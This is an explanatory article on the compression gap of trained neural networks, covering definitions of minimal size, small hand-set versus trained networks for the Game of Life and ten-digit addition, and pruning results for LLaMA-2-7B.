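# How far trained neural networks are from minimal size: the evidence from compression

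## What minimal size means and how compression measures it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a sentence, for example, and outputs numbers that encode a label or a prediction. In all but toy cases, a training procedure sets the constants from examples. The resulting networks are often larger than their tasks need. Engineers have been deleting parts of trained networks, a practice called pruning, since the late 1980s. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 81 papers on pruning and found that many networks shrink substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. How far they could shrink in principle is a harder question that first requires some definitions.

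The building block of a network is a weighted sum. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products and one further constant (a bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. A layer is a row of units that all read the same inputs, and in a deep network each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies about the simplest case there is, with one input x and a single layer of h units:

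f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each unit has three adjustable numbers, or parameters, and the output bias d is one more, so the network has 3h + 1 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, but most of them are used in the same sort of way.

Training starts from random parameter values. The network makes predictions on some examples, and a formula scores how wrong they are; the average score is the loss. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the process, usually many thousands of times. A language model's task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model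 gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. A model that always divides its probability equally among eight tokens, one of which is correct, has a perplexity of 8.

### What to count, what to match, what to allow

The minimal size of a network for a task is the size of the smallest network that reaches a stated performance on it. This depends on the unit of size, the performance required and the family of networks considered.

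A network's size depends on whether we count its parameters or the number of times it uses them. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbors are on. A network can predict the next grid by repeating one small calculation at every cell. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) uses such a network, with 25 parameters, on grids of 32 by 32 cells. Each run uses every parameter once at each of the 1,024 cells, for a total of 25,600 uses. Doubling the grid's width and height would quadruple that total without adding any parameters.

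Parameter and operation counts can also diverge in language models. Most language models are ordinary transformers, in which one run takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the two counts rise together. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds operations without adding parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that a model with 410 million parameters, looped four times, predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The looped model therefore has almost a third fewer parameters than the ordinary model it matches, but needs about 1.7 times as many operations to train. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, show that the ranking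 of whole model families can reverse depending on which count is used. Sparse models differ in the opposite direction, because they have enormous numbers of parameters but use only a few of them for each input.

A circuit, in the theorist's sense, is a set of elementary operations wired together, and its size is the number of operations. Many compression studies instead report the fraction of parameters removed, which has no fixed relation to the number of operations. Blalock and colleagues point out that a weight applied across a large image accounts for more computation than one applied across a small image, so two methods can delete equally many weights and save very different amounts of computation. Pruning also usually sets weights to zero, by multiplying them by a mask of ones and zeros, rather than physically removing them, and the hardware may not be able to skip the zeros. Papers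 also define the compression ratio differently. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that if a tenth of the weights survive, some papers give the ratio as 10 and others as 10%.

Bits are a third unit, and in some ways the most accurate, since a parameter stored in 32 bits can hold far more information than one stored in 4. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to reach the lowest loss on held-out text with weights and training code that together fit into 16 megabytes. Leaving the code aside, that is room for 4 million parameters at 32 bits each or 32 million at 4 bits. Counting the code also prevents entrants from shrinking the weights by moving information into the program. The AdderBoard challenge, maintained by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, asks for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, and it counts only distinct parameters.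 In one entry, the 36-parameter *TinyAdder*, a value sent to many outputs therefore counts once and a direct copy doesn't count at all. In *Infinity Machine*, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan (2026) had AI agents work on the problem. They found a five-parameter adder, then lowered the count to one by rewriting the other four parameters as constants in the program, but a stricter count put the total back at five.

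The next choice is how to measure performance, which can determine whether a compression counts as successful. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) that compared a model with 24 distinct layers to one with 12 layers run twice, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary one, but its perplexity was worse, at 7.90 against 7.40. Halving the number of distinct layers therefore improved performance as measured by word problems but failed to preserve it as measured by perplexity.

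The strictest standard, identical outputs on every input, is too strict to be of much use. Farrugia-Roberts notes that in the one-layer networks above, the weight settings that allow any exact compression are vanishingly rare, though training does not pick settings at random. Practical studies therefore accept some error. The minimum size then depends on how much error is allowed, and a larger tolerance permits a smaller network. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (Isik, Weissman and No, 2021) treats the problem as a trade-off between the number of bits used to represent the network and the distortion of its output.

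Minimal size also depends on the family of networks considered. The minimum within one design can be well above the minimum across all designs, and Blalock and colleagues found that pruning a network generally helps less than switching to a better architecture. But if the family is too broad, the question can become almost meaningless. *Looped World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Giannou and colleagues (2023) that looped transformers with a constant number of parameters can simulate arbitrary programs, which are supplied as part of the input. Unless the input also counts toward the size, the number of parameters is then almost no guide to how complicated the task is.

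### The compression gap

With those choices fixed, the compression gap is the ratio

G = S(trained) / S(min)

where S(trained) is the size of the trained network and S(min) the minimal size at equal performance. A gap of 1 means that nothing smaller would do.

For example, suppose that training has produced f(x) = 0.5 + 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1). The two units respond to x identically, so one unit with an outgoing weight of 5 can replace both: f(x) = 0.5 + 5·tanh(x + 1). This reduces seven parameters to four, so the ratio G is 1.75, or 2 if we count units instead of parameters. No smaller network of this family would work, because one with no units can only output a constant. Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast procedure that takes any network of this kind and finds the smallest one that computes exactly the same function. If the weights may change slightly, the problem becomes computationally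 hard.

For realistic networks nobody knows S(min). What a compression study delivers is one smaller network that works, and that network's size is an upper bound on the minimum. It follows that

G ≥ S(trained) / S(compressed)

and nothing follows in the other direction. A method that fails to shrink a network below half its size may have hit the true minimum, or it may just be a weak method.

The AdderBoard contest shows how provisional such bounds are. It grew out of an exercise in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest adder they could with at least 99% accuracy. They returned networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Contestants who set the weights by hand later got down to 10 parameters, and then an agent took eight minutes to produce the five-parameter design that Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports. For the same 1,644-parameter trained network, the known lower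 bound on the gap therefore rose from 1 to 164 and then to about 329.

Bounding the gap from above requires a lower bound on S(min), and so an argument that rules out every smaller network. Counting gives the crudest such bound. At most 2^b networks can be stored in b bits, so together they compute at most 2^b different functions. There are 2^1024 yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs, so at least one of them needs 1,024 bits or more. The argument does not identify which one, however, and the tasks people train networks on, such as addition, are much more regular than a typical function of this kind.

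### Networks that exist and networks that training finds

S(min) as defined so far is the representable minimum, the size of the smallest network that can compute the function, even if someone has to work out its weights by hand. The learnable minimum is the size of the smallest network that a given training procedure can reliably train to compute the function. It can't be smaller than the representable minimum, and it may be much larger.

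A network large enough to compute a function can still be too small to learn it reliably. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) chose the game because a minimal exact solution was available for comparison. That solution has 25 parameters and predicts the next grid perfectly when a person sets their values. According to Ahmed and Davis, gradient descent from random starting values succeeded in 3 of 64 runs, and only networks three times as wide succeeded more than half the time.

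The learnable minimum for a task depends heavily on the network's design. The original network used the most common activation function, ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Ahmed and Davis tried ten activation functions in the minimal network, with 16 training runs each. ReLU failed in all 16 runs, while squaring the number instead, still with 25 parameters, succeeded in 15. Sixteen runs is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. A better design or training procedure can therefore lower the learnable minimum without any change in the task.

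A compressed network's size can fall between the two minima. If the network still performs the task, the representable minimum is at most its size. Compression alone doesn't show whether training could have reached that network directly or needed the original's extra size to reach it.

### How strong a claim about gradient descent

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, have sometimes used the smallest circuit for a task as a stand-in for a trained model. Paul Christiano's *Open question*, for example, asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a reasoner with goals of its own, though he adds that realistic learning procedures favor simplicity in other ways, such as reusing weights. Whether the smallest circuit is a good stand-in depends in part on how far trained models are from minimal size.

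"Gradient descent finds the smallest circuit" can mean several things. Taken literally, it means that G equals 1, and a single successful compression of a normally trained network is evidence against it. A looser version allows G to be as high as some fixed factor, say 10, for any task and any starting network size. A compression refutes this version if it shrinks a network by more than that factor, and a gap that keeps growing with network size would rule out every fixed factor. The weakest version says only that training favors smaller solutions, meaning that it reaches the simpler weight settings that fit the data more often than a random draw from all such settings would. This could be true even if G were a thousand, so compression results can't refute it. Testing it requires experiments on training itself.

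A defender of the stronger versions has a fair reply to the compression evidence. Ordinary gradient descent works inside a fixed architecture; it begins with N parameters and ends with N parameters, so by a raw count it never makes anything smaller. The claim has to be about the function the network ends up computing. Perhaps that function is a small circuit in a large box, and most of the box is idle. Write S(f) for the size of the smallest network that computes the trained network's own function f. Then the gap splits into two factors:

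G = [S(trained) / S(f)] × [S(f) / S(min)]

The first factor measures idle capacity, and the second measures whether training settled on a complicated function when a simpler one would have scored as well. Only the second counts against the defender. Compression puts a lower bound on the product but reveals little about the size of each factor, because showing that the second is large would require a lower bound on S(f), which is as hard to prove as any other lower bound. The first factor still matters a great deal for arguments about what else a trained network might have room to compute, because idle capacity is room that training did not remove.

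## Small tasks where a very small solution is known

Compression starts from a trained network and shrinks it. For a few small tasks, somebody has already written out a tiny network that solves the task, so researchers can instead measure how much bigger a network has to be before training finds a solution. They have studied this most closely for Conway's Game of Life and for the addition of ten-digit numbers.

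### The Game of Life

In the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. The hand-set network of Springer and Kenyon applies this rule in three steps. Write N for the number of neighbors that are on and c for the cell's own state, 1 or 0. The network computes

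u = ReLU(N + 0.1c − 3)

v = ReLU(N + c − 2)

next state = ReLU(v − 10u)

v is positive when enough cells are on, and u is positive when there may be too many. For a live cell with three live neighbors, v is 2 and u is 0.1, so the result is 1. With four live neighbors, v is 3 and u is 1.1, so the result is negative and the cell dies. The last layer pushes the result closer to 0 or 1. Each of the two filters in the first layer has nine weights and a bias, the second layer has three parameters, and the last layer has two, for a total of 25.

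Only 3 of 64 training runs at this size (4.7%) found a solution, and the success rate exceeded one half only when the network was three times as wide. Springer and Kenyon trained each network on a million random boards and counted a run as a success only if the network ended up predicting every cell correctly.

Tripling the width more than triples the number of parameters, because each filter in the second layer takes input from every filter in the first. A network m times as wide as the minimal one has 2m² + 22m + 1 parameters, which is 25 at m = 1 and 85 at m = 3. Ahmed and Davis give 69 for the wider network, but its layers have 60, 21 and 4 parameters, which add up to 85. Measured in parameters, the smallest learnable ReLU network was about 3.4 times the size of the hand-set one.

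Predicting two steps ahead widened the gap. Two copies of the hand-set network, one feeding the other, do this with 48 parameters, but no trained network of that size succeeded. The success rate passed one half at four times the width, with 453 parameters, or 9.4 times the hand-set number. For three, four and five steps, it stayed below one half at every width tested, up to 24 times the minimum. A three-step network that wide has 24,865 parameters, compared with 71 in the hand-set one. However, wide networks did better at four steps than at three, and Springer and Kenyon suspect noise, among other explanations.

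The small networks were also very sensitive to their starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights from which a 25-parameter network had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one weight at random, and trained again, 128 times. About a fifth of the runs failed, and more than half failed when they flipped four to six signs. When they instead flipped one sign in a finished solution and resumed training, about 90% of runs never recovered the rule. So gradient descent did not reliably find the smallest solution, even when it started one sign away. Springer and Kenyon also cite Nye and Saxe (2018), who found that minimal networks for the fast Fourier transform and parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) learned only from starts close to a solution.

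### Why a few spare units help

Springer and Kenyon attribute the benefit of width to luck, in line with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that training succeeds when some small part of the network happens to start with suitable weights. A network three times the minimal width contains 45 overlapping copies of the minimal one (15 pairs of first-layer filters, times three filters in the second layer). If each copy had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. With only three independent chances, this would fall to 13%. The measured success rate was above 50%, which luck could explain even if the copies are far from independent.

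Teacher-student experiments show the effect more cleanly. A network with known weights, the teacher, labels the data, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. Since the teacher produced the labels, a network of its size is enough to reproduce them.

The simplest case can be worked out on paper. Let the teacher be a single unit, y = ReLU(x), with inputs that are positive half the time, and let the student be ReLU(wx) with one trainable weight w. If w starts out positive, gradient descent moves it to 1 and the student matches the teacher exactly. If w starts out negative, as it does in half of all random starts, training fails. The student then outputs zero for every positive x, and a small change in w doesn't alter that, so the positive inputs provide no gradient even though the student is wrong on all of them. The negative inputs push w up toward zero, where the student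 outputs zero for every input and learning stops.

Now let the student be a sum of m such units. It learns the task if at least one weight starts positive, which happens with probability 1 − 2^(−m). That is 50% for one unit, 75% for two and almost 97% for five. After a successful run, the positive weights add up to 1 and the others have shrunk to zero, so a single unit could replace the whole network. The extra units were needed only to make training reliable, but they remain afterward. In this example, the compression gap is entirely idle capacity, and the function that training found is as simple as possible.

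In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) studied larger teachers, which add up k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors, and students with the same number of units. For k between 6 and 20, they gave a computer-assisted proof that the loss has bad local minima, meaning weight settings that are not the best possible, but that any small change makes worse. In their experiments, training often ended at such points, and more often as k grew, but giving the student a few extra units made this much rarer. An extra unit adds new directions in which the weights can move, so a local minimum for the smaller student may not be one for the larger student.

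### Gradient descent or the architecture

The Game of Life results so far all come from ReLU networks, and ReLU suits this rule poorly. As the number of live neighbors rises, the correct output goes from off to on and back to off. A ReLU unit can only ramp in one direction, so the network has to combine two ramps with carefully placed starting points. As with the one-weight student, a unit also has zero gradient on any input where it outputs zero, so gradient descent can't use that input to adjust the unit's weights.

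Besides squaring, Ahmed and Davis tried SiLU at the same size. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips a little below zero before it rises, and it learned the rule in 15 of 16 runs. They also tried a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients train along with the weights. It succeeded in all 128 runs, but the coefficients bring the total to 34 parameters. With the coefficients frozen, leaving 25 trainable parameters, the success rate fell to 78%. All 16 of their ReLU runs failed, but this is weak evidence of a difference from the earlier study, because a method that works 4.7% of the time will fail 16 times in a row almost half the time.

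The rest of the training setup matters about as much. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) dropped the final sharpening layer, which leaves 23 parameters, and ran each configuration 100 times. When they trained on random boards with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, networks with ReLU succeeded in 24% of runs and networks with tanh in the first layer succeeded in 89%, although tanh had failed in all of Ahmed and Davis's runs.

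| Activation | Study | Trainable parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Springer and Kenyon | 25 | 4.7% of 64 |
| ReLU | Ahmed and Davis | 25 | 0% of 16 |
| ReLU | Bibin and Dereventsov | 23 | 24% of 100 |
| tanh | Ahmed and Davis | 25 | 0% of 16 |
| tanh, first layer only | Bibin and Dereventsov | 23 | 89% of 100 |
| SiLU | Ahmed and Davis | 25 | 94% of 16 |
| Polynomial, frozen coefficients | Ahmed and Davis | 25 | 78% of 128 |
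| Polynomial, trained coefficients | Ahmed and Davis | 34 | 100% of 128 |

The two tanh results come from different setups. Bibin and Dereventsov tried seven learning rates (the size of each training step) and, for tanh, chose one 30 times as large as Ahmed and Davis used. They also kept ReLU in the second layer and trained on boards with 38% of cells on, a density they took from Springer and Kenyon, whose minimal networks had learned best from boards with a little over a third of the cells on. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, so a failure at some size is weak evidence of what gradient descent can do at that size with other settings.

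For one step of the game, most of the gap that Springer and Kenyon measured came from a poor match between ReLU and the rule. With a better activation function, the smallest network that can learn the rule shrinks from 85 parameters to about 25, the size of the hand-set network.

The 25-parameter hand-set solution uses ReLU, but other activation functions allow smaller solutions. One is squaring, which succeeded in 15 of Ahmed and Davis's 16 runs. If z = N + c/2 − 3, then z² is 0 or 0.25 in the three situations where the next state is on, and at least 1 in all others. One filter, a squaring and a threshold are therefore enough, which takes 12 parameters (ten for the filter and two for the threshold). The squaring network in those runs had 25, about twice as many as it needed, and that may be part of why it learned so easily. Springer and Kenyon report in a footnote that a reviewer showed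 them a smaller network with a single filter, whose output is 0 for two live neighbors, 1 for three and −1 otherwise. Adding the cell's own state and checking whether the total is positive gives the next state. They call their own network minimal only among conventional ReLU networks.

Predicting several steps remains hard. For two steps, Bibin and Dereventsov either applied the same 23 parameters twice or trained a separate set for each step, 46 in all. With tanh, Adam and random boards, the shared version succeeded in 44% of runs and the separate one in 15%. When they trained on a single board designed to contain the informative patterns, the rates rose to 81% and 68%. At three or more steps, no run succeeded. Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, so it is unknown whether their activation functions would also let networks this small learn to predict several. In all of these studies, a person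 chose the activation function, learning rate and boards, and gradient descent adjusted only the weights.

### Ten-digit addition

The AdderBoard contest provides a second comparison, and many more people have worked on it. Papailiopoulos keeps one leaderboard for networks with trained weights and another for networks whose weights a person or an agent set directly. An entry must use attention, the operation that takes a weighted average over earlier tokens in a transformer, and must produce the sum one digit at a time.

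The smallest hand-set design, the five-parameter network that Santhanalakshmi Ganesan reports, works from the ones column upward. One attention head (one such weighted average) reads the two digits in the current column. The other compares the sum of the previous column's two digits, s, with the digit the network wrote there, o. If that column produced a carry, s − o is 9 or 10; otherwise, it is 0 or −1. In 7 + 5, for example, s is 12 and o is 2, so the difference is 10 and there is a carry. One parameter is an angle of 36 degrees, which arranges the digits around a circle so that 9 + 1 comes back to 0. Another doubles an average to turn it into a sum, a third sets the threshold for a carry, and the remaining two make the attention and the threshold sharp.

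Trained networks started much larger, with more than a thousand parameters, and several entrants then noticed that accuracy collapsed below about 800. This was a limit of the early designs, though it could easily have been mistaken for the smallest learnable size. By spring 2026 the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes one with 57, the smallest trained adder among these results.

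Zarechnev compares his 57-parameter trained network with hand-set networks of 36 to 40 parameters and concludes that training requires 1.43 times as many parameters. Smaller hand-set networks have since appeared, and his network is 5.7 times the size of the leaderboard's 10-parameter entry and 11.4 times the size of the five-parameter network. As in the Game of Life, the trained and hand-set records use different designs, so these ratios reflect design as well as training. The agent that built the five-parameter adder chose its weights directly, so it is not known whether training could find them from a random start.

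Training might not find a very small solution even when one exists, and Liu gives some reasons why in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*. He replaced attention with a simpler operation that combines neighboring positions, and calculated that around ten parameters should be enough for 99.5% accuracy. The network that learned the task had 181. His small solution needs three weights in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, which he found hard to learn, and its few ReLU units can get stuck at zero if their initial weights are unlucky. He wasn't trying to find the smallest network that would train, so 181 is only a loose upper bound on its size.

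### How the 57-parameter adder got small

Zarechnev worked with the AI model Claude, starting from another contestant's trained design with 242 parameters. In each round, they trained a network, inspected its weights for signs of redundancy, built a smaller design that excluded it, and trained that design from a new random start. After twelve rounds, they had a design with 57 parameters.

Some of the redundancy was easy to see. One trained network placed its ten digits on an ellipse whose axes differed by half a percent, so the next design used a circle, which needed one fewer parameter. Another had a row of weights that were all close to zero, and removing it eliminated three parameters. In these cases gradient descent had found a solution that needed fewer parameters than the design had, much as it did for the one-unit teacher's student with its leftover weights. Training doesn't remove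 parameters, so removing the extra ones required changing the design.

Other savings left no such trace. The matrix that feeds digits into the attention layer and the matrix that produces the output looked unrelated after training, with a cosine similarity of −0.30 (identical directions would give 1). Zarechnev expected that forcing them to be equal would ruin the network, as it had in an earlier, wider design, but it worked in the smaller one. The network with separate matrices could already have represented this solution, but training had led to a different one. The last round, which cut the network from 67 parameters to 57, was similar. It reused the output matrix for a third purpose, and the new network ended up with quite different weights in the parts that the two designs share. This is some evidence, from one project, that gradient descent misses smaller solutions that are available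 to it.

Success also depended heavily on the training data. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, almost never occur in random sums. Zarechnev at first filled 30% of the training data with carry-heavy sums, and about one in ten runs at 75 parameters learned to add. When he started with 80% and phased these sums out on a fixed schedule, all three of his runs at 74 parameters succeeded. For the 57-parameter network, he lists a single random seed that works. Training can therefore find a solution at that size, but it may need a larger network to do so reliably.

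### What the parameter counts leave out

AdderBoard's parameter count includes a shared weight only once and excludes fixed position codes, the numbers that represent each token's position in a transformer's input. The 67-parameter version of MicroAdder saved four parameters by switching from learned position codes to fixed ones. The fixed codes use a radius of 3.5 and a slope of 0.15, close to the 3.56 and 0.17 that the previous network had learned. Part of what training had found is therefore now built into the design and left out of the count.

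According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, a rival contest also counts frozen parameters and most other numbers that the model stores. The 57-parameter network has ten frozen values, so including them brings its count to 67. Both contests count shared weights only once.

Sharing weights can greatly reduce a network's parameter count without reducing its computation. In the hand-set Game of Life network, 18 of the 25 parameters equal 1. If they all refer to one shared number, the count falls to 8 and the network performs exactly the same operations. Much of MicroAdder's later progress was similar. As it shrank from 78 parameters to 57, sharing weights or fixing their values eliminated 18 parameters, and removing part of the computation eliminated only three. The final network still performs more than 100 multiplications by a weight for each token, not counting the comparisons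 between tokens in attention.

A low parameter count can also depend on high numerical precision. The *TinyAdder* network, with 36 hand-set parameters, gives each digit a tenth of the weight of the next more significant digit, so that a single internal value can hold a whole ten-digit number. An ordinary 32-bit number keeps only about seven decimal digits, and the network runs on 64-bit numbers instead. Stored at that precision, its 36 parameters take up 2,304 bits, while the trained network's 57 parameters would take up 1,824 bits at 32 bits each. A ranking by bits could therefore put the trained network ahead of this hand-set one, though the comparison is rough because the stored weights may not all need the precision that the calculation does.

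The difference is largest for circuit size. When the five-parameter adder writes an 11-digit answer, each of its two heads attends to 22 to 32 tokens for each digit. That is about 600 comparisons in total, while adding column by column takes a few dozen elementary steps. The network with the fewest parameters is therefore far from the smallest circuit for addition, and the contest gives no reason to expect the two to coincide.

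## Pruning trained networks

Nobody knows how to write out by hand a small network that recognizes photographs or predicts text, so the evidence about minimal size for such tasks comes from shrinking trained networks. The oldest way to shrink them is pruning. A pruning method scores each weight by its estimated importance to the network, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and trains the remaining weights further to compensate. It repeats this cycle until the network reaches the intended sparsity, the fraction of its weights that are zero.

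The simplest score is the weight's size, ignoring its sign. This is a crude guide, because a small weight may multiply large inputs. A more careful score estimates how much the loss would rise without the weight. If a weight w changes by a small amount Δ, then approximately

change in loss = g·Δ + ½·H·Δ²

Here g is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and H is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes as the weight moves. Training has already brought the network near a low point, where the slope is close to zero, so the term with g drops out. Deleting the weight means moving it from w to 0, so Δ is −w, and the estimated damage is

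score = ½·H·w²

Deleting a weight therefore raises the loss only slightly if the weight is already near zero or if the loss barely curves in its direction. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 has a score of 0.0125, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 10 has a score of 0.05, so the larger weight should be deleted first. Ranking by size would delete the smaller one first, which by this estimate would raise the loss four times as much.

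The score looks at one weight at a time, which can mislead. Suppose that a network's output is w₁x + w₂x, with both weights equal to 1, that x² averages 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Each weight then has a score of 0.5, but deleting both raises the loss by 2, twice the sum of the scores. Deleting one and retraining costs nothing at all, because the other weight can grow to 2. This is why it usually works better to delete weights in small batches, with training in between, than to delete them all at once. (Some researchers instead return the surviving weights to their original starting values and train again, a variant that belongs with the lottery ticket hypothesis.)

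Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025) note in *OPTIMA* that finding the best possible mask is NP-hard even for a single layer, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Every practical method therefore relies on approximations.

Pruning had its most famous successes on image-recognition networks. In 2015, Han and colleagues removed roughly nine tenths of the weights of several well-known networks without losing accuracy, and Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Unseen Frontier* that sparsities of 90% or more were common in that line of work. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* that this tenfold reduction is a poor guide to language models for two reasons. The image datasets were small enough that a dense network (one with no deleted weights) soon stopped benefiting from more training,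 so it had capacity to spare. Simply scaling down an image network of that era also gave poor results, and most pruning papers did not compare their pruned networks with small dense ones.

### One network, several compressors

LLaMA-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights and a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 95% of its weights in several ways. SparseGPT, a widely used method, goes through the network once, layer by layer, deleting weights and adjusting the others so that each layer's outputs on some sample text change as little as possible. The pruned model had a perplexity of 5,619, which makes it useless. When Jang and colleagues then trained the surviving weights on 524 million tokens, the perplexity fell to 18.75. Their own method, BEST,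 reached 13.48 with the same amount of training.

The same number of weights survived in all three cases. For several years many researchers believed in a limit somewhere between 50% and 70% sparsity, which came from the pruning method. From the one-shot result alone, one would have concluded that LLaMA-2-7B needs far more than 5% of its weights to predict text at all.

BEST combines three older ideas. It scores each weight by ½·H·w², where H is the curvature. Estimating H for billions of weights would normally take too much computation, but Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Near a low point of the loss, this average roughly tracks the curvature, so BEST uses it instead. BEST also ranks all the network's weights together rather than deleting the same share from every layer. On OPT-125M, a much smaller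 language model, ranking the weights together improved perplexity at 90% sparsity from 44.49 to 43.84. When weights were scored by size instead, ranking them together worsened perplexity from 47.62 to 54.79, because some matrices have generally smaller weights and a common threshold nearly emptied them.

The next component is the schedule. BEST deletes weights in 50 rounds during the first half of its training and leaves the mask alone after that. If pruning lasts T steps, the sparsity after t steps is

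S(t) = S(final)·[1 − (1 − t/T)³]

For a target of 95%, this schedule reaches 55% sparsity a quarter of the way through, 83% at the halfway point and 93.5% at three quarters. Deletion is fast while many weights are dispensable and slows as they run out. To measure how much gradual deletion helps, Jang and colleagues used the same score to delete all the selected weights at once, then retrained for just as long. At 70% sparsity the difference in perplexity was only 0.01, but at 90% the one-step version ended at 14.11 and BEST at 11.60.

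The last component of BEST is its learning rate schedule, which raises the rate over the first tenth of the run and lowers it steadily afterward. A very sparse network needs large training steps to recover, but large steps at the start would damage the weights learned in the original training.

Two other recent methods are designed for the same extreme sparsities. Lee and colleagues' ELSA keeps two copies of the weights, one trained to reduce the loss and one that is always sparse, and pulls them toward each other until they match. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes ETAPS, which deletes weights gradually, as BEST does, but freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of corrections to them. This saves so much memory that ETAPS can prune LLaMA-2-7B on one GPU, where ELSA uses four. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B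 after pruning.

| Method | Retraining tokens | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, one shot | none | 1,514 | 5,619 | no valid result |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| ELSA | 67 million | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ETAPS | 67 million | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| BEST | 67 million | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| BEST | 524 million | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

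With 67 million retraining tokens each, BEST does better than ETAPS, and ETAPS does better than ELSA. (Randrianantenaina and colleagues also ran ELSA themselves and got 27.98, 33.22 and 55.58.) But the amount of retraining matters at least as much as the method. Retraining on eight times as many tokens, from a broader collection of text, lowered BEST's result from 24.34 to 13.48 at 95% sparsity, and plain SparseGPT with the longer retraining beat every method with the shorter retraining. Even the longer retraining used only 524 million tokens, less than 0.03% of the two trillion that LLaMA-2 was originally trained on. Still longer retraining would probably lower these numbers further, so the table doesn't establish the limit of pruning.

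The failure of one-shot pruning is also evidence about whether most of a large network is idle. If idle weights were weights that do nothing, deleting them would do no harm, even with the rest left unchanged. Wanda, another one-shot method, deletes weights without adjusting the others. When Mozaffari and colleagues used it to delete half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, perplexity rose from 5.84 to 9.64, so the weights Wanda chose were not all idle in this literal sense. Retraining recovers much of this kind of loss because the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted ones, as in the example with two equal weights. A smaller network might also compute exactly the original function with quite different weights, so capacity can still be idle in a looser sense.

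### Which sparsity counts as equal performance

Compressing a network bounds its distance from minimal size only if the smaller network performs as well as the original. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss that pruning adds is the natural logarithm of the pruned network's perplexity divided by the original's. For BEST at 70% sparsity, this is ln(7.52/5.47), or 0.32 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). The same calculation gives these added losses at the other sparsities:

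| Sparsity | Perplexity | Added loss (nats per token) | Reduction in number of weights | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 0 | 1 | 59.7 |
| 70% | 7.52 | 0.32 | 3.3 | 52.1 |
| 90% | 11.60 | 0.75 | 10 | 42.3 |
| 95% | 13.48 | 0.90 | 20 | 39.7 |
| 99% | 19.67 | 1.28 | 100 | 37.8 |

An added loss of 0.32 nats means that the pruned model gives the correct next token, on (geometric) average, 73% of the probability that the original did. LLaMA-2-13B, with nearly twice as many weights as the 7-billion model, has a perplexity of 4.88, which corresponds to a loss 0.11 nats lower. Deleting 70% of the weights therefore raises the loss almost three times as much as nearly doubling the size of the model lowers it. By this standard none of the pruned models in the table is equal to the original, and the hundredfold reduction at 99% is almost no evidence of how large a network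 of the original quality has to be.

The pruned network that comes closest to matching its original has 50% sparsity. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B so that two of every four neighboring weights are zero, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit. They retrained it with the original model as a teacher (distillation), on about 2% as many tokens as the original training used. Perplexity rose by 0.09, or about 0.02 nats, and the average score on a set of multiple-choice tasks rose by 0.36 points. Most people would call the two networks equal, which puts the compression gap of LLaMA-2-7B at about 2 or more.

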